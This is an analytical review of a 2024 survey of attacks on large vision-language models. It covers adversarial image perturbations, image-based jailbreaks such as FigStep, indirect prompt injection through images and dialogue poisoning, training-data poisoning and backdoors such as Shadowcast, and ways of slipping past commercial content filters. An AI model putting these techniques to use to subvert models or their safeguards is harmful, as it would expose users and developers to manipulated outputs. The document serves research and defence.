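# "A Survey of Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models" by Daizong Liu and colleagues (2024)

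## What the survey says: its definition of an attack and the resources it lists

*A Survey of Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models*, by Daizong Liu and colleagues (2024), reviews research on how people can trick, misuse or tamper with AI models that read images as well as text. A large vision-language model (LVLM) takes an image and a text prompt and answers in text. For example, a user might upload a photograph of a street and ask what the sign on the left means. The survey sorts attacks from roughly two years of papers into four kinds. Adversarial attacks change an input, often too slightly to notice, so that the model answers wrongly. Jailbreaks draw out content that safety training should prevent. Prompt injection plants instructions in the text or image for the model to follow. The fourth kind covers both data poisoning, which is tampering with training data, and backdoors, which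 are hidden behaviours that appear only when a chosen trigger is present. The survey ends with six directions for further research.

Daizong Liu and Mingyu Yang share the first authorship. Liu and Wei Hu, the corresponding author, were then at Peking University. Yang, Xiaoye Qu and Pan Zhou were at Huazhong University of Science and Technology in Wuhan, and Yu Cheng was at the Chinese University of Hong Kong. Liu and colleagues posted the paper on arXiv on 10 July 2024 and replaced it two days later with a file of the same size, which suggests small corrections. A journal version followed in 2025. *SGHA-Attack* (2026), another attack paper, cites it as a 21-page article with the same title in *IEEE Transactions on Neural Networks and Learning Systems*, volume 36, number 11. The formulas and counts below come from the preprint of 12 July 2024.

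The preprint opens with an introduction and a background section that defines an attack and lists what attackers use. It then covers the four kinds of attack and future directions, and ends with a short conclusion.

### How an image reaches the language model

An LVLM has three parts. The vision encoder is usually a Vision Transformer, which cuts the image into small squares and computes a list of numbers for each. An adapter then converts those lists into a form the language model can use. In LLaVA, a widely studied open model, the adapter is a single linear layer, which multiplies each list by a matrix. BLIP-2 uses a more elaborate adapter called the Q-Former, a small network that condenses the image into a short series of summaries. The language model then processes the adapter's output much as it processes the words of the prompt, and writes the answer.

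Liu and colleagues explain the danger in general terms, saying that combining two kinds of input opens routes of attack that a text-only model does not have. A more concrete explanation is that an attacker can only replace a word or leave it alone, whereas pixel values are close to continuous. The attacker can shift many thousands of pixel values by tiny amounts, each in the direction that makes a wrong answer more likely, and the picture still looks the same to a person. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Attention! Your Vision Language Model Could Be Maliciously Manipulated*, argue from experiments and theory that these models are particularly susceptible to attacks through the image.

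Developers seldom train a vision encoder from scratch, and Mei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PA-Attack*, describe the encoder as standardised and often shared across models. An image that confuses one popular encoder therefore has a fair chance of confusing several products built on it.

### The formula, and what it leaves out

The notation is compact. *M* is the model, *x* the image and *t* the prompt, so that *M*(*x*, *t*) is the model's ordinary answer. For a captioning task the prompt is empty, and the answer is the caption. *P* stands for whatever the attacker does to the image, the prompt or both, and *t*′ for the text the attacker wants to see. A jailbreak or a prompt injection succeeds when

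*M*(*P*(*x*), *P*(*t*)) = *t*′, or when the output is a harmful text that safety training should have blocked.

For adversarial attacks Liu and colleagues turn the definition into an optimisation problem. They use a loss *L*, a number that is small when the model's answer is close to a given text and large when it is far away. In a targeted attack, where the attacker has a particular answer in mind, the task is to

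minimise over *P*: *L*( *M*(*P*(*x*), *P*(*t*)), *t*′ ).

In an untargeted attack any wrong answer will do, so the attacker wants to get as far as possible from the original answer, *t*-out. Here the preprint has a slip. It prints the objective as

−min over *P* of *L*( *M*(*P*(*x*), *P*(*t*)), *t*-out ),

with the minus sign in front of the minimum. Suppose an attacker is choosing among three changes to an image, and the losses against the original answer come out at 0.1, 2 and 5. The smallest is 0.1, so the printed expression equals −0.1, and it belongs to the change that left the answer almost as it was. The minus sign belongs inside:

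minimise over *P*: −*L*( *M*(*P*(*x*), *P*(*t*)), *t*-out ).

Now the three candidates score −0.1, −2 and −5, so the minimum is −5 and the most disruptive change is selected. This is the same as maximising the loss. A specialist will understand what was meant despite the error, but a student who coded the line as printed would get an attack that selects the least disruptive change.

Both objectives include the limit ‖*P*‖ ≤ ε, where ε (epsilon) is the perturbation budget, so that the change stays small enough to escape notice. The notation is loose here too, since *P* is an operation and the limit should apply to the difference it makes. Ai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Attacking Hard-Label Large Vision-Language Models with Model-Sensitive Adversarial Patch Designs*, which Liu co-wrote, write the changed image more clearly as *x*′ = *x* + δ, where δ is the added noise or patch. Their experiments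 use budgets of 8/255 and 16/255. On the usual reading, a budget of 8/255 means that no colour value changes by more than 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. The limit has no such plain meaning for a prompt, because there is no obvious scale for measuring the replacement of one word with another.

A larger problem is that the definition keeps *M* fixed. It covers only changes to the inputs of a finished model, but data poisoning happens earlier and changes the model itself. A user can then submit an ordinary photograph and question, so that *P* changes nothing, and still get the false answer that the attacker trained in. The definition covers backdoors only in part, because showing the trigger changes the input but planting it usually doesn't. The formula therefore leaves out one of the four kinds of attack in the survey's taxonomy. To cover these cases, the definition would need a training set *D*,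 a model *M* that depends on *D*, and an attacker who may alter *D*. *A Survey of Safety on Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) avoids the problem by treating the training phase separately from the inference phase, when the finished model answers questions.

### What the attacker knows

Liu and colleagues also distinguish three levels of attacker access. A white-box attacker has full access to the model, including its architecture, parameters and gradients. A gray-box attacker has access to only part of the model, such as the vision encoder, or develops the attack on a surrogate, a similar model the attacker can inspect, and hopes it also works on the target. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and see the outputs.

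The white-box tools all use the gradient, which gives how much the loss would change in response to a small change in each pixel. The Fast Gradient Sign Method (FGSM) uses only the sign of each entry in the gradient and moves every pixel one step in that direction. Projected Gradient Descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and brings the image back within the budget whenever a step exceeds it. The C&W attack, named after Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, includes the size of the change in the objective, so it searches for the smallest change that still works. Researchers developed all three to attack image classifiers, before large vision-language models existed.

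An attacker who cannot see the model's gradients has to rely on its outputs. The Simple Black-box Attack (SimBA) makes a random change, queries the model, and keeps the change if the loss went up. The Random Gradient-Free method (RGF) tries a number of random directions and estimates the gradient from the differences between the outputs. Both methods need a number after each query, but a commercial chatbot returns text, a problem the preprint does not address. In this hard-label setting, where the attacker sees only the final text, the number has to be computed from that text. Ai and colleagues do this by using a separate text encoder to score how close two answers are in meaning.

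Attacks are less effective when they have less access to the model. In the comparison that Ai and colleagues print, PGD with full access reaches a success rate of 0.91 after 10 queries. NES, which estimates gradients from random samples much as RGF does, reaches 0.72 after a thousand or more queries, even though it still receives scores from the model.

Researchers do not all use these three labels the same way. Liu and colleagues count an attack through a surrogate as gray-box, but many others call it black-box because the attacker knows nothing about the target. *VEAttack*, a 2026 conference paper, describes black-box attacks as the ones that rely on proxy models and keeps "gray-box" for attacks on the vision encoder alone. Liu has since switched to "black-box" as well. *Towards Building Model/Prompt-Transferable Attackers against Large Vision-Language Models* (Cai, Liu and colleagues,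 2025), which shares four of the survey's six authors, applies the term to the targets of transferred attacks, and Liu's 2026 paper with Ai refers to "transfer-based black-box attacks".

The survey's table of adversarial attacks has eighteen entries, of which ten are white-box, seven gray-box and one black-box. But three of the gray-box entries include closed commercial systems such as GPT-4V or Bard among their targets, and the attackers could not see the internals of those systems. Under the now common usage, these three would count as black-box, bringing that total to at least four. The labelling therefore partly explains the impression that almost nobody had attacked a closed model by mid-2024.

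### Datasets, models and defences

The survey lists twelve datasets. Seven are general collections for ordinary vision tasks, from which attackers take clean images to alter: MS-COCO (164,000 images), ImageNet (14 million), Flickr30K, VizWiz, VQA-v2, OK-VQA and LLaVA-Instruct150K. The entry for MS-COCO lists no text, which is an oversight, because the collection has captions and attack studies use them. The other five datasets concern safety: RealToxicityPrompts (100,000 texts), ToxicChat (10,000), AdvBench and SafeBench (500 each), and MM-SafetyBench (5,000 images and 5,000 texts). Only MM-SafetyBench contains images, so anyone testing a visual jailbreak with the other four had to make their own. Many papers, according to the survey, built their own datasets with image generators such as Stable Diffusion, so their results are hard to compare.

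Thirteen models make up the list of open-source targets. Arranged by vision encoder, they show how much the field leaned on a few components.

| Vision encoder | Models, with the language model in brackets |
|---|---|
| EVA ViT-g | BLIP-2 (Flan-T5 or OPT), InstructBLIP (Vicuna), MiniGPT-4 (Vicuna), MiniGPT-v2 (LLaMA-2), BLIVA (Vicuna) |
| CLIP ViT-L | LLaVA (Vicuna), LLaVA-1.5 (Vicuna-v1.5), OpenFlamingo (MPT), LLaMA Adapter V2 (LLaMA) |
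| Others | Flamingo (Chinchilla), PandaGPT (Vicuna), Qwen-VL (Qwen), SPHINX-X (Mixtral) |

Two encoders serve nine of the thirteen models. An attack that works on "five different LVLMs" may have met only two ways of seeing.

Flamingo does not belong on the list, because DeepMind described the model in 2022 but appears never to have released its weights. That is why other researchers built OpenFlamingo, which has its own entry in the same table. The same confusion appears in the attack tables, which list Flamingo as the target of a white-box attack. Nobody outside DeepMind could have run such an attack on the original, so the model tested was almost certainly OpenFlamingo. Liu and colleagues separately name the closed models GPT-4V, Bard, Claude 3 and Gemini Pro Vision as common black-box targets.

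Researchers still use many of the models and datasets the survey lists. For their 2026 paper, Ai and colleagues ran the main experiments on BLIP-2, InstructBLIP, MiniGPT-4 and LLaVA-1.5, with images from MS-COCO and ImageNet, and added shorter tests on Qwen2-VL, Intern-VL, GPT-4V and Claude 3.5. Promptfoo's vulnerability database entry *Enhanced LVLM Encoder Transfer* lists BLIP-2 and LLaVA-1.5 among the models compromised in another 2026 attack paper. Testing new attacks on old targets allows comparison with earlier attacks, but it also means that much of the evidence concerns models from 2023. Applied work has moved to newer models faster. The medical study *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* covered 594 attacks on four models outside the survey's thirteen (Claude-3 Opus, Claude-3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Reka Core) and found all four susceptible.

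A short table lists ten defences. Five act at inference, while the model is in use. Three of these reword or extend the prompt to make the model more cautious, and two, JailGuard and ECSO, try to detect jailbreaks. (The table labels these two "anonymous detection", presumably a slip for "anomaly detection".) The other five act during training. Three train the model with robust written feedback or prompts, and two use further fine-tuning or contrastive learning, which trains a model to represent matching examples similarly and mismatched ones differently. The running text mentions two methods missing from the table, one that cleans up harmful answers and one that corrects the prompt.

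The table is of limited use to defenders because it gives only a type and a two- or three-word idea for each defence. It includes no success rates and doesn't show which attacks each defence stops. Elsewhere, Liu and colleagues write that many LVLMs have dynamic defences, which may include adaptive retraining, but the table has no example of that.

### When an attack counts as a success

Most of the surveyed papers report an attack success rate (ASR), the number of successful attacks divided by the number attempted. Liu and colleagues warn that deciding what counts as successful is not trivial. For attacks that aim to produce a particular text, they give two measures. An attack meets Contain if the text appears anywhere in the answer, and Exactmatch only if the answer is that text and nothing else.

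In a hypothetical case, an attacker makes ten attempts to get a model to reply "no vehicle ahead". Four answers consist of exactly those words, two include them in a longer sentence, and four describe the road correctly. The attack scores 60% on Contain, which counts all six answers that include the target, and 40% on Exactmatch, which counts only the four exact matches. Both figures are correct, but if one paper reports the first and another reports the second, readers will mistake two equally effective attacks for a strong one and a weak one.

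Evaluating open-ended tasks requires judging what the answers mean, and the survey distinguishes three ways to do this. People can read the answers, or a rule can compare them with a reference, for example by counting shared phrases. Another model can also judge them, either by measuring how similar two texts are or by deciding whether a jailbreak has occurred. Each method has its own errors, and a model that too readily counts answers as jailbreaks will raise the measured success rate of every attack it is used to evaluate.

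Even a single paper can use different criteria for a successful attack. Ai and colleagues first define a targeted attack as successful only if the answer exactly matches the chosen text. But their procedure stops once the answer's similarity in meaning to that text passes 0.8, and their main results are similarity scores. For the target text "Unknown", these scores are mostly between 0.80 and 0.88, while answers to unaltered images already score between 0.37 and 0.52.

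## Experiments behind the four kinds of attack

### Adversarial attacks

Liu and colleagues subdivide adversarial attacks by the attacker's level of access. The eighteen entries in their table come from seventeen papers, because work by Wu and colleagues on web-browsing agents appears twice. All eighteen attacks alter the image, and seven also alter the text. Most attackers wanted the model to give a wrong description or one they had chosen. But Gao and colleagues made models write needlessly long answers, which wastes energy and time, and Fu and colleagues made a model call outside tools that the attacker chose.

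Zhao, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models*, tried to make a model give a chosen answer. Their attacker had no access to the target model's internals, could not change the user's question, and could change each pixel value by at most 8/255 of its full range. They generated an image from the sentence they wanted the model to produce. Then they adjusted an unrelated photograph until a surrogate encoder represented it in nearly the same way as the generated image, and gave the result to six open models. They also tried matching the photograph's representation directly to that of the sentence. This worked better on the surrogates but worse on all six targets, which suggests that it exploited quirks of the surrogates.

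In a second stage, they queried the target itself. They scored its answers with a text encoder, as Ai and colleagues later did, and used the scores to estimate which way to change the pixels. Liu and colleagues classify the whole study as gray-box, although the second stage needs only the target's answers.

The table gives the average similarity between each model's answers and the chosen sentences.

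| Target model | Unaltered image | After transfer | After transfer and queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP | 0.450 | 0.755 | 0.846 |
| UniDiffuser | 0.402 | 0.700 | 0.743 |
| Img2Prompt | 0.461 | 0.476 | 0.791 |
| BLIP-2 | 0.452 | 0.543 | 0.638 |
| LLaVA | 0.388 | 0.400 | 0.542 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 0.417 | 0.522 | 0.614 |

Transfer worked best on BLIP, which Zhao and colleagues also name among their surrogates. It had almost no effect on LLaVA or Img2Prompt, and only the queries had a clear effect on those two. Zhao and colleagues claim a "surprisingly high success rate" in their abstract, but these figures are averages of a similarity score, with no threshold for success. An average of 0.542 could come from a few complete successes or from many answers that moved slightly towards the target.

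In *How Robust is Google's Bard to Adversarial Image Attacks?*, Dong, Chen and colleagues (2023) attacked commercial chatbots. They altered 100 images, changing each pixel value by at most 16/255 of its range, to make three surrogate encoders represent each image as differently as possible from the original. They tested Bard in September 2023 and GPT-4V, OpenAI's first GPT-4 model with image input, in October. An attack counted as successful only if the chatbot misidentified the main object, so an invented detail or a wrong colour was not enough.

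| Chatbot | Wrong object, unaltered images | Wrong object, altered images | Altered images refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bard | 0% | 22% | 5% |
| Bing Chat | 2% | 26% | 30% |
| GPT-4V | 0% | 45% | 0% |
| ERNIE Bot | 4% | 86% | 0% |

Dong and colleagues conclude that Bard was the most robust of the four. However, it got only four fewer images wrong than Bing Chat, and Bing Chat's refusals complicate the ranking. Bing Chat detected noise in 30 of the altered images and declined to describe them. It got 26 of the other 70 wrong, or 37%, which is not far from GPT-4V's 45%.

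Attacks also worked better when prepared on more surrogate encoders. In a smaller trial with twenty images, attacks prepared on a single encoder fooled Bard at most once, while attacks prepared on all three fooled it four times. On the full set, attacks prepared on whole vision-language models succeeded 10% of the time, compared with 22% for those prepared on encoders. Dong and colleagues suggest this is because vision encoders resemble one another, whereas the language model inside a commercial chatbot is much larger than the open ones and behaves differently.

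These results describe four products as they stood in the autumn of 2023, but later papers sometimes cite them as evidence about current models. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) cites the 22% to support the view that closed models "remain vulnerable", although Google had renamed Bard as Gemini nearly two years earlier.

### Jailbreaks

Liu and colleagues sort jailbreak methods into three groups: computed perturbations, human-readable manipulations of the prompt, and "other methods". The last group includes a jailbreak through poisoned training data, two evaluations of existing attacks, and a review of the jailbreak literature, which is not an attack.

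Qi, Henderson and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models*, used full access to the model to compute a perturbation. They adjusted an image until the model, given that image, was more likely to write 66 derogatory sentences they had collected. They then paired the image with requests on other subjects, and the model complied with many of them. Their explanation draws on prompt tuning, in which developers adapt a model to a task by optimising its input and leaving its weights unchanged. They suggest that the image similarly tuned the model towards harmful behaviour in general.

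For the main test, the researchers gave 40 harmful instructions to MiniGPT-4, sampled ten answers to each, and read the answers themselves. The table shows the share of answers that carried out the instruction.

| Type of request | Ordinary image | Altered within 16/255 | Altered without limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on an identity group | 26.2% | 61.5% | 78.5% |
| Disinformation | 48.9% | 58.9% | 91.1% |
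| Violence or crime | 50.1% | 80.0% | 84.0% |
| Malice towards humanity | 20.0% | 50.0% | 63.3% |

The first column shows that MiniGPT-4 complied with about half the requests for disinformation and for help with violence or crime even with an ordinary picture of a panda, so the attack weakened a safeguard that was already weak. A version of LLaVA that uses LLaMA-2-Chat, a language model with much more safety training, is a better test. On a benchmark of 1,225 prompts that invite toxic text, it gave toxic answers 9.2% of the time with an ordinary image and 52.3% of the time with an image computed for that model. Stronger safety training therefore did not stop an attacker with full access to the model.

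Images computed on other models had much less effect. The best one from MiniGPT-4 raised LLaVA's rate to 17.9%, and the best from InstructBLIP to 20.6%. These figures overstate the attack's typical effect, because Qi and colleagues report only the strongest of several images for each pair of models. They also tried a defence called DiffPure, which adds noise to an image and then uses an image generator to clean it up. In most settings it brought MiniGPT-4's toxic answers back to about the level without an attack, though Qi and colleagues warn that an attacker who knew about the defence might get around it.

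*FigStep* (Gong, Ran and colleagues, 2023) puts the forbidden request in a picture as legible text and pairs it with a harmless typed prompt. The attack requires neither gradients nor access to the model. Across 500 questions and six open models, its average success rate was 82.5%, compared with 44.8% when the same questions were typed as plain text. People judged all the answers.

The 82.5% is high partly because Gong and colleagues tried the attack five times on each question and counted it as a success if any try worked. On a smaller set of 50 questions, a single try succeeded 82% of the time on LLaVA-1.5 but at most about 60% of the time on MiniGPT-4 and CogVLM. The plain-text baseline is also too low for CogVLM, at 8.2%, because that model often misunderstood typed questions when it had no image. Without CogVLM, the averages are 52.1% for plain text and 81.6% for the attack, so the gain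 shrinks from 38 points to about 30. Success rates on the smaller set were also 18 to 20 points lower when an automated judge scored the answers than when people did.

The most informative result comes from Gong and colleagues, who compared the same requests as typed text and as pictures of the text. When they typed everything, they succeeded on 60% of the smaller set with LLaVA-1.5, 30% with MiniGPT-4 and none with CogVLM. When they moved the request into the picture, the rates were 92%, 90% and 82%. This supports their explanation that developers had trained the language model to refuse harmful text but had not extended that training to input from the vision encoder. Without a suitable typed prompt beside the picture, however, the models seldom did what the attacker wanted.

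Gong and colleagues also compared their method with that of Qi and colleagues, using 150 questions that MiniGPT-4 had never answered when asked in plain text. Qi and colleagues' optimised image succeeded on 30% of questions about illegal activity, 6% of those about hate speech and 10% of those about malware, while Gong and colleagues' pictures of legible text succeeded on 82%, 38% and 86%. The comparison was somewhat uneven, because Qi and colleagues computed one image for all purposes whereas Gong and colleagues made a new picture for each question. It still shows that the more technical attack was no more dangerous than a picture of text, which anyone who can type can make.

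### Prompt injection

Liu and colleagues divide prompt injection into unimodal attacks, which use the image or the text, and multimodal attacks, which use both. This division leaves out who the victim is, which matters more in practice. In a jailbreak the user attacks the model, whereas the experiments in *Abusing Images and Sounds for Indirect Instruction Injection in Multi-Modal LLMs* (Bagdasaryan, Hsieh and colleagues, 2023) have an outsider attack the user. The outsider puts an altered picture on a website or in an email, and the harm begins when the user uploads it to a chatbot and asks what it shows. Because the user supplies the picture, even a chatbot with no internet connection is exposed.

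Bagdasaryan and colleagues had full access to the two models they attacked, LLaVA and PandaGPT. In the simpler form of their attack, they computed a change to an image or a sound recording that made the model's first answer match a text they had chosen. In one example, a user asks PandaGPT about a recording and gets a phishing message.

The other form, dialogue poisoning, exploits the fact that a chatbot processes the whole conversation, including its own earlier answers, before each new answer. The attacker makes the model's first answer contain an instruction, which then remains in the conversation the model processes. Bagdasaryan and colleagues used this method to make LLaVA talk like a pirate while still answering questions about the picture correctly. They acknowledge an obvious weakness, which is that the user can read the planted instruction in the first answer.

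Bagdasaryan and colleagues show that the attack is possible on two small models, but they give only a handful of examples and no success rate. They set no limit on the size of the change, and they warn that the examples may not be fully reproducible because the models' answers vary at random.

They first tried the obvious method of writing the instruction in the picture, and it did not work on either model. Within months, Gong and colleagues were getting success rates of 84% and 88% with legible text on two versions of LLaVA-1.5. The aims differed, so the comparison is loose, but the results would make sense if models got better at following an attacker's text as they got better at reading text in images.

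Attacks can do more harm when the model can act, as with agents that operate websites by looking at screenshots. Liu and colleagues describe an attack on such agents by Wu and colleagues, who altered one image on a page, using CLIP as a surrogate. The attack carried over to agents built on GPT-4V, GPT-4o, Gemini and Claude, even though the image filled only a small part of the screenshot. Liu and colleagues give no success rate and say only that the agents "sometimes" misbehaved. They list the attack as adversarial, but for anyone running such an agent it is an injection, since a stranger's image changes what the agent does on the user's behalf.

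By October 2026 researchers were treating injection through images as a known technique. *Walking the Embedding Space* (2026) studies how to extract stored data from systems that look up documents and images before answering. Its attack delivers the instruction through an image, which the paper expressly does not claim as a contribution. The paper also points out that the defences in practical use, such as classifiers that look for instructions, check the text but not the pixels. Such filters would not catch the altered pictures of Bagdasaryan and colleagues.

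### Data poisoning and backdoors

Attacks in the fourth category usually happen during fine-tuning, when a developer adapts an existing model with a smaller dataset. Liu and colleagues use a simple subdivision because they found few papers, one on poisoning and five on backdoors.

Xu, Yao and colleagues (2024) demonstrate a poisoning attack in *Shadowcast*. In one of their four tasks, they wanted a model to identify photographs of Donald Trump as Joe Biden. They captioned photographs of Biden accurately, then altered the pixels imperceptibly so that the vision encoder represented each photograph as if it showed Trump. Anyone checking the data would see pictures of Biden with matching captions. A model trained on them learns to associate Biden's name with the numbers that the encoder produces for Trump.

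Xu and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5 on 3,500 ordinary image-text pairs and added between 5 and 200 poisoned ones. With more than 50 poisoned pairs, the model identified new pictures of Trump as Biden over 95% of the time. In a similar task, it mistook a car's engine warning light for the low-fuel light over 80% of the time. The model's scores on two standard benchmarks hardly changed, so routine testing would probably have missed the attack.

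The other two tasks involved persuasion, such as getting the model to describe junk food as nutritious. These results need more caution because LLaVA-1.5 already described video games as good for physical health in about half the test images before any poisoning. GPT-3.5 scored the answers, and the scoring looks sound because it matched the judgments of human readers 99% of the time on the sample they checked.

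The fifty poisoned examples made up 1.4% of a small dataset. If the attack depends on the share of poisoned data, an attacker would need about 2,100 poisoned pairs to do the same to a dataset of 150,000, such as LLaVA-Instruct150K, but if it depends on the number, fifty would be enough. Xu and colleagues varied the number of poisoned pairs but not the size of the clean dataset, so we can't tell from their experiment which matters. The attack also became weaker when they prepared the images on a different model. They tested no method designed to detect or remove the poison, but they did test two common ways of processing training images. Random cropping and resizing didn't stop the attack in any of the four tasks, and JPEG compression stopped it in one.

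Among the backdoor papers, Ni and colleagues used physical objects as triggers for a model that helps drive a car. Liang and colleagues compared six existing backdoors and found that they carried over better to new conditions when the trigger was largely unrelated to particular images or models.

Unlike the other backdoor attacks, the one in *Test-Time Backdoor Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2024), by Lu and colleagues, does not alter the training data. It alters the images that a trained model receives, so that a trigger in the text prompt causes the harmful answer. Liu and colleagues class it as a backdoor attack because the attacker sets it up at one time and activates it at another. That describes the behaviour fairly, but the method is an adversarial attack on an image. A developer could therefore inspect every training example and still be vulnerable, while a defence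 that cleans incoming images might help.

### From small open models to commercial systems

Most of these experiments used open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. Some required open models, because Xu and colleagues had to retrain their target and Qi and colleagues had to compute their target's gradients. Open models also allow controlled comparisons that can identify a cause, such as the one between typed and pictured words. But the success rates may not carry over to commercial products, which differ from small open models in their encoders, their safety training and the filters around them.

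Tests of transfer between open models close less of this gap than the term "black-box" implies. *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (2026) reports on a method for hardening models. In one of its tests, attacks prepared on LLaVA are tried on OpenFlamingo, and the reverse. Both models normally use a CLIP encoder, so the attacks may be prepared and tested on the same component. Even between these two models, the direction of transfer matters. The new method beat an earlier one by 4.0 points on a measure of caption quality when the attacks were prepared on LLaVA, but by only 0.6 when they were prepared on OpenFlamingo.

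A product's filters can fail in the same way as its model. In 2023 Bard used detectors to avoid describing pictures of faces and violent or pornographic scenes. Dong and colleagues attacked these detectors and got 36 of 100 toxic images past the toxicity detector. At the usual limit on how much an image could be altered, the face detector missed only 4% of high-resolution portraits and 8% of low-resolution ones. Doubling that limit raised the figures to 7% and 38%.

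A revised version of *FigStep* reports tests of GPT-4V and GPT-4o on a set of 50 questions. Typed requests succeeded 18% of the time with GPT-4V and 28% with GPT-4o. Putting the text in a picture raised the rates to 34% and 48%, still well below the 82.5% average on open models. Gong and colleagues attribute GPT-4V's lower rate to a tool that OpenAI had added to detect harmful text in images. When they changed the pictures to get past such a tool, the rates rose to 70% and 62%. GPT-4V's rate rose even though each question was tried five times instead of ten, so testing it with only the standard attack would have understated the danger by at least half.

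## Later experiments on the six open problems

Liu and colleagues end the survey with six directions for research. They want attacks that need no knowledge of the model, attacks that transfer from one model to another, and attacks that coordinate changes to the image and the text. They also suggest exploiting biases in training data and having people and AI tools work together on attacks. Finally, they propose common benchmarks, because researchers use different models, datasets, and measures of success.

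Five of the six problems are therefore about developing attacks. Liu and colleagues argue that developers who understand a weakness can repair it. The attack of Gong and colleagues, which uses text in pictures, shows how this can work, since a tool that detects such text can weaken the attack. Computed noise has no such simple remedy, so publishing a better way to make it may help attackers well before it helps developers.

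The worry grows as attacks become more practical, since anyone with an account can use a method that needs only a chatbot's answers. Liu, Yang and colleagues, in *Pandora’s Box*, the first major follow-up to the survey, acknowledge that people could misuse their method against commercial services. It still succeeded 75% to 92% of the time against four existing defences. That is useful to developers who relied on one of those defences, but the paper offers no replacement. The case for attack research is stronger when it tests a defence that people actually use or identifies a cause that developers can address than when it mainly shows that a known attack now takes fewer resources or is harder to spot.

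### Attacks without knowledge of the model

*Pandora's Box*, presented at NeurIPS in 2024, has four of the survey's six authors, and its abstract describes the first problem in nearly the same words as the survey. NeurIPS took submissions that May, two months before the survey appeared, so the first problem probably describes work already under way.

The researchers wanted a single patch that an attacker could paste onto any image to get the same false answer to any question. They tried random patterns in random positions and kept the best one. They then made many small random changes to it and queried the model with the patched images. They used a text encoder to score how close each answer came to the target text, "Unknown", and chose the next step based on the changes that brought the answers closer. They allowed 70,000 queries in total.

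On LLaVA with images from MS-COCO, average similarity to the target rose from 0.433 to 0.830. About a third of that gain came from giving more weight to steps that had made progress, since the score without this weighting was 0.698. Hostile targets were harder. In a test on LLaVA with generated images, "I hate people" scored 0.716, while "Unknown", "I cannot answer" and "I am sorry" all scored about 0.84. A model could plausibly give those three answers when something covers part of the picture, but that can't fully explain the gap, because "A photo of a cat" scored 0.852. The researchers attribute the lower scores for harmful targets to the models' safety constraints.

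The similarity scores make the attack look more reliable than it is. To compare the patch with an earlier attack, the researchers also counted successes on OpenFlamingo. The patch succeeded in 84% of question-answering tests but only 51% of captioning tests. For captioning on the same image collection, they report an average similarity of 0.803 with a model they call Flamingo. If that model was OpenFlamingo, as seems almost certain, the attack can average about 0.8 and still fail about half the time.

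The term "universal" also needs qualifying, because a patch made for LLaVA with MS-COCO images lost more than half of its effect when the type of picture changed. It scored only 0.624 on generated images and 0.587 on images from VQAv2, where unaltered images already scored about 0.46.

Liu, Yang and colleagues criticise earlier work for testing only open models and ignoring real applications, but their own four targets are also open models. Their attack uses only the models' answers, as an attack on a commercial service would have to. But sending 70,000 queries to a commercial service is much harder than sending them to a model on one's own hardware, because the company charges for each query and can watch for suspicious patterns.

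In *Spatial-Spectral Homogeneous Attacks on Physical-World Large Vision-Language Models* (AAAI 2026), Liu, Chen and Hu design a patch that can be printed. They start from a natural picture, such as one of a dog, and alter it to blend into its surroundings. While preparing the patch, they simulate changes in lighting, distance and camera angle so that the printed version still works when photographed. They allow the attack 10,000 queries.

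The targets were again four open models. With digital images from MS-COCO, LLaVA-1.5 gave exactly the target answer, "I don't know", 87.5% of the time. The researchers then printed patches, placed them in real scenes and took 100 photographs, and the rate fell to 75.7%. The other three models gave the exact answer between 71.5% and 73.1% of the time. This is good evidence that the attack can still work after a patch is printed and photographed, although 100 photographs cannot cover much of the variety in the scenes a robot or car would encounter.

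HardPatch, the attack Ai and colleagues published in November 2026, makes a new set of patches for each image. It divides the image into 49 squares and blanks out each in turn to find the ones that most affect the answer. It then fills up to four of those squares with noise and adjusts the noise by querying the model. In a control test, blanking the squares without adding noise left the similarity to the target at about 0.46 to 0.48, roughly the level of an unaltered image, so the attack does more than hide part of the picture.

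Of these three attacks, only HardPatch has results for commercial models. Its average similarity to the target was 0.759 on GPT-4V and 0.772 on Claude 3.5. Ai and colleagues give no scores for unaltered images on either model, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Unaltered images scored at most 0.52 on the open models, which suggests the effect is real.

The query count is harder to accept. Ai and colleagues write that HardPatch typically needs 100 to 300 forward passes, meaning runs of the model. But their settings specify 200 trial changes at each of 100 steps, or 20,000 passes for the first square alone. They also report an average time of 2.4 minutes, which would be about 1,400 passes at their own figure of about 0.1 seconds per pass. These numbers cannot all be for the same procedure. The difference matters because 300 queries per image would be affordable on a commercial service,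 whereas 20,000 would use more than a quarter of the *Pandora's Box* budget to attack only one image.

Ai and colleagues list the number of queries required as a limitation. They also note that they tested mainly digital images, without the effects of lighting or camera angle, and that patches that work on many images are still hard to make.

*Pandora's Box* claims the first attack using only a model's inputs and outputs, and the AAAI paper claims the first attack on these models in the physical world. Two years after *Pandora's Box*, Ai and colleagues make essentially the same claim when they call theirs the first hard-label attack. They also write that nobody has investigated patches against LVLMs, although their reference list includes both earlier papers. An old draft may explain this. The AAAI paper cites a 2024 manuscript by Liu and Hu, and the question in its title, whether patches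 can fool hard-label models, also appears in Ai and colleagues' conclusion. The AAAI claim is also too broad, since the survey describes an earlier backdoor that used physical objects as triggers.

### Transfer between models

An attacker can avoid most of these queries by preparing the image on a surrogate model. In their second direction, Liu and colleagues call for attacks that transfer between models and write that existing attackers "fail to consider this characteristic". This overstates the gap, because the survey's table includes several attacks built on transfer, including those of Zhao and colleagues and Dong and colleagues. The open question was how to make transfer reliable.

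Cai and colleagues try to alter images with a pattern that relies less on the quirks of one model or the wording of one question. They separate an altered image into its original content and the added pattern, and measure how much the model's answer depends on each. They use mutual information, which is high when knowing one thing makes another much easier to predict. The attack increases the answer's dependence on the added pattern and reduces its dependence on the original content.

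*AnyAttack* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2024) instead trained a network on LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million image-text pairs, to produce noise for any target image. Adding the noise to an unrelated photograph makes a surrogate encoder represent the photograph as if it were the target. The training needs no labels because each image serves as its own target, and the trained network can produce noise for a new target without a separate optimisation.

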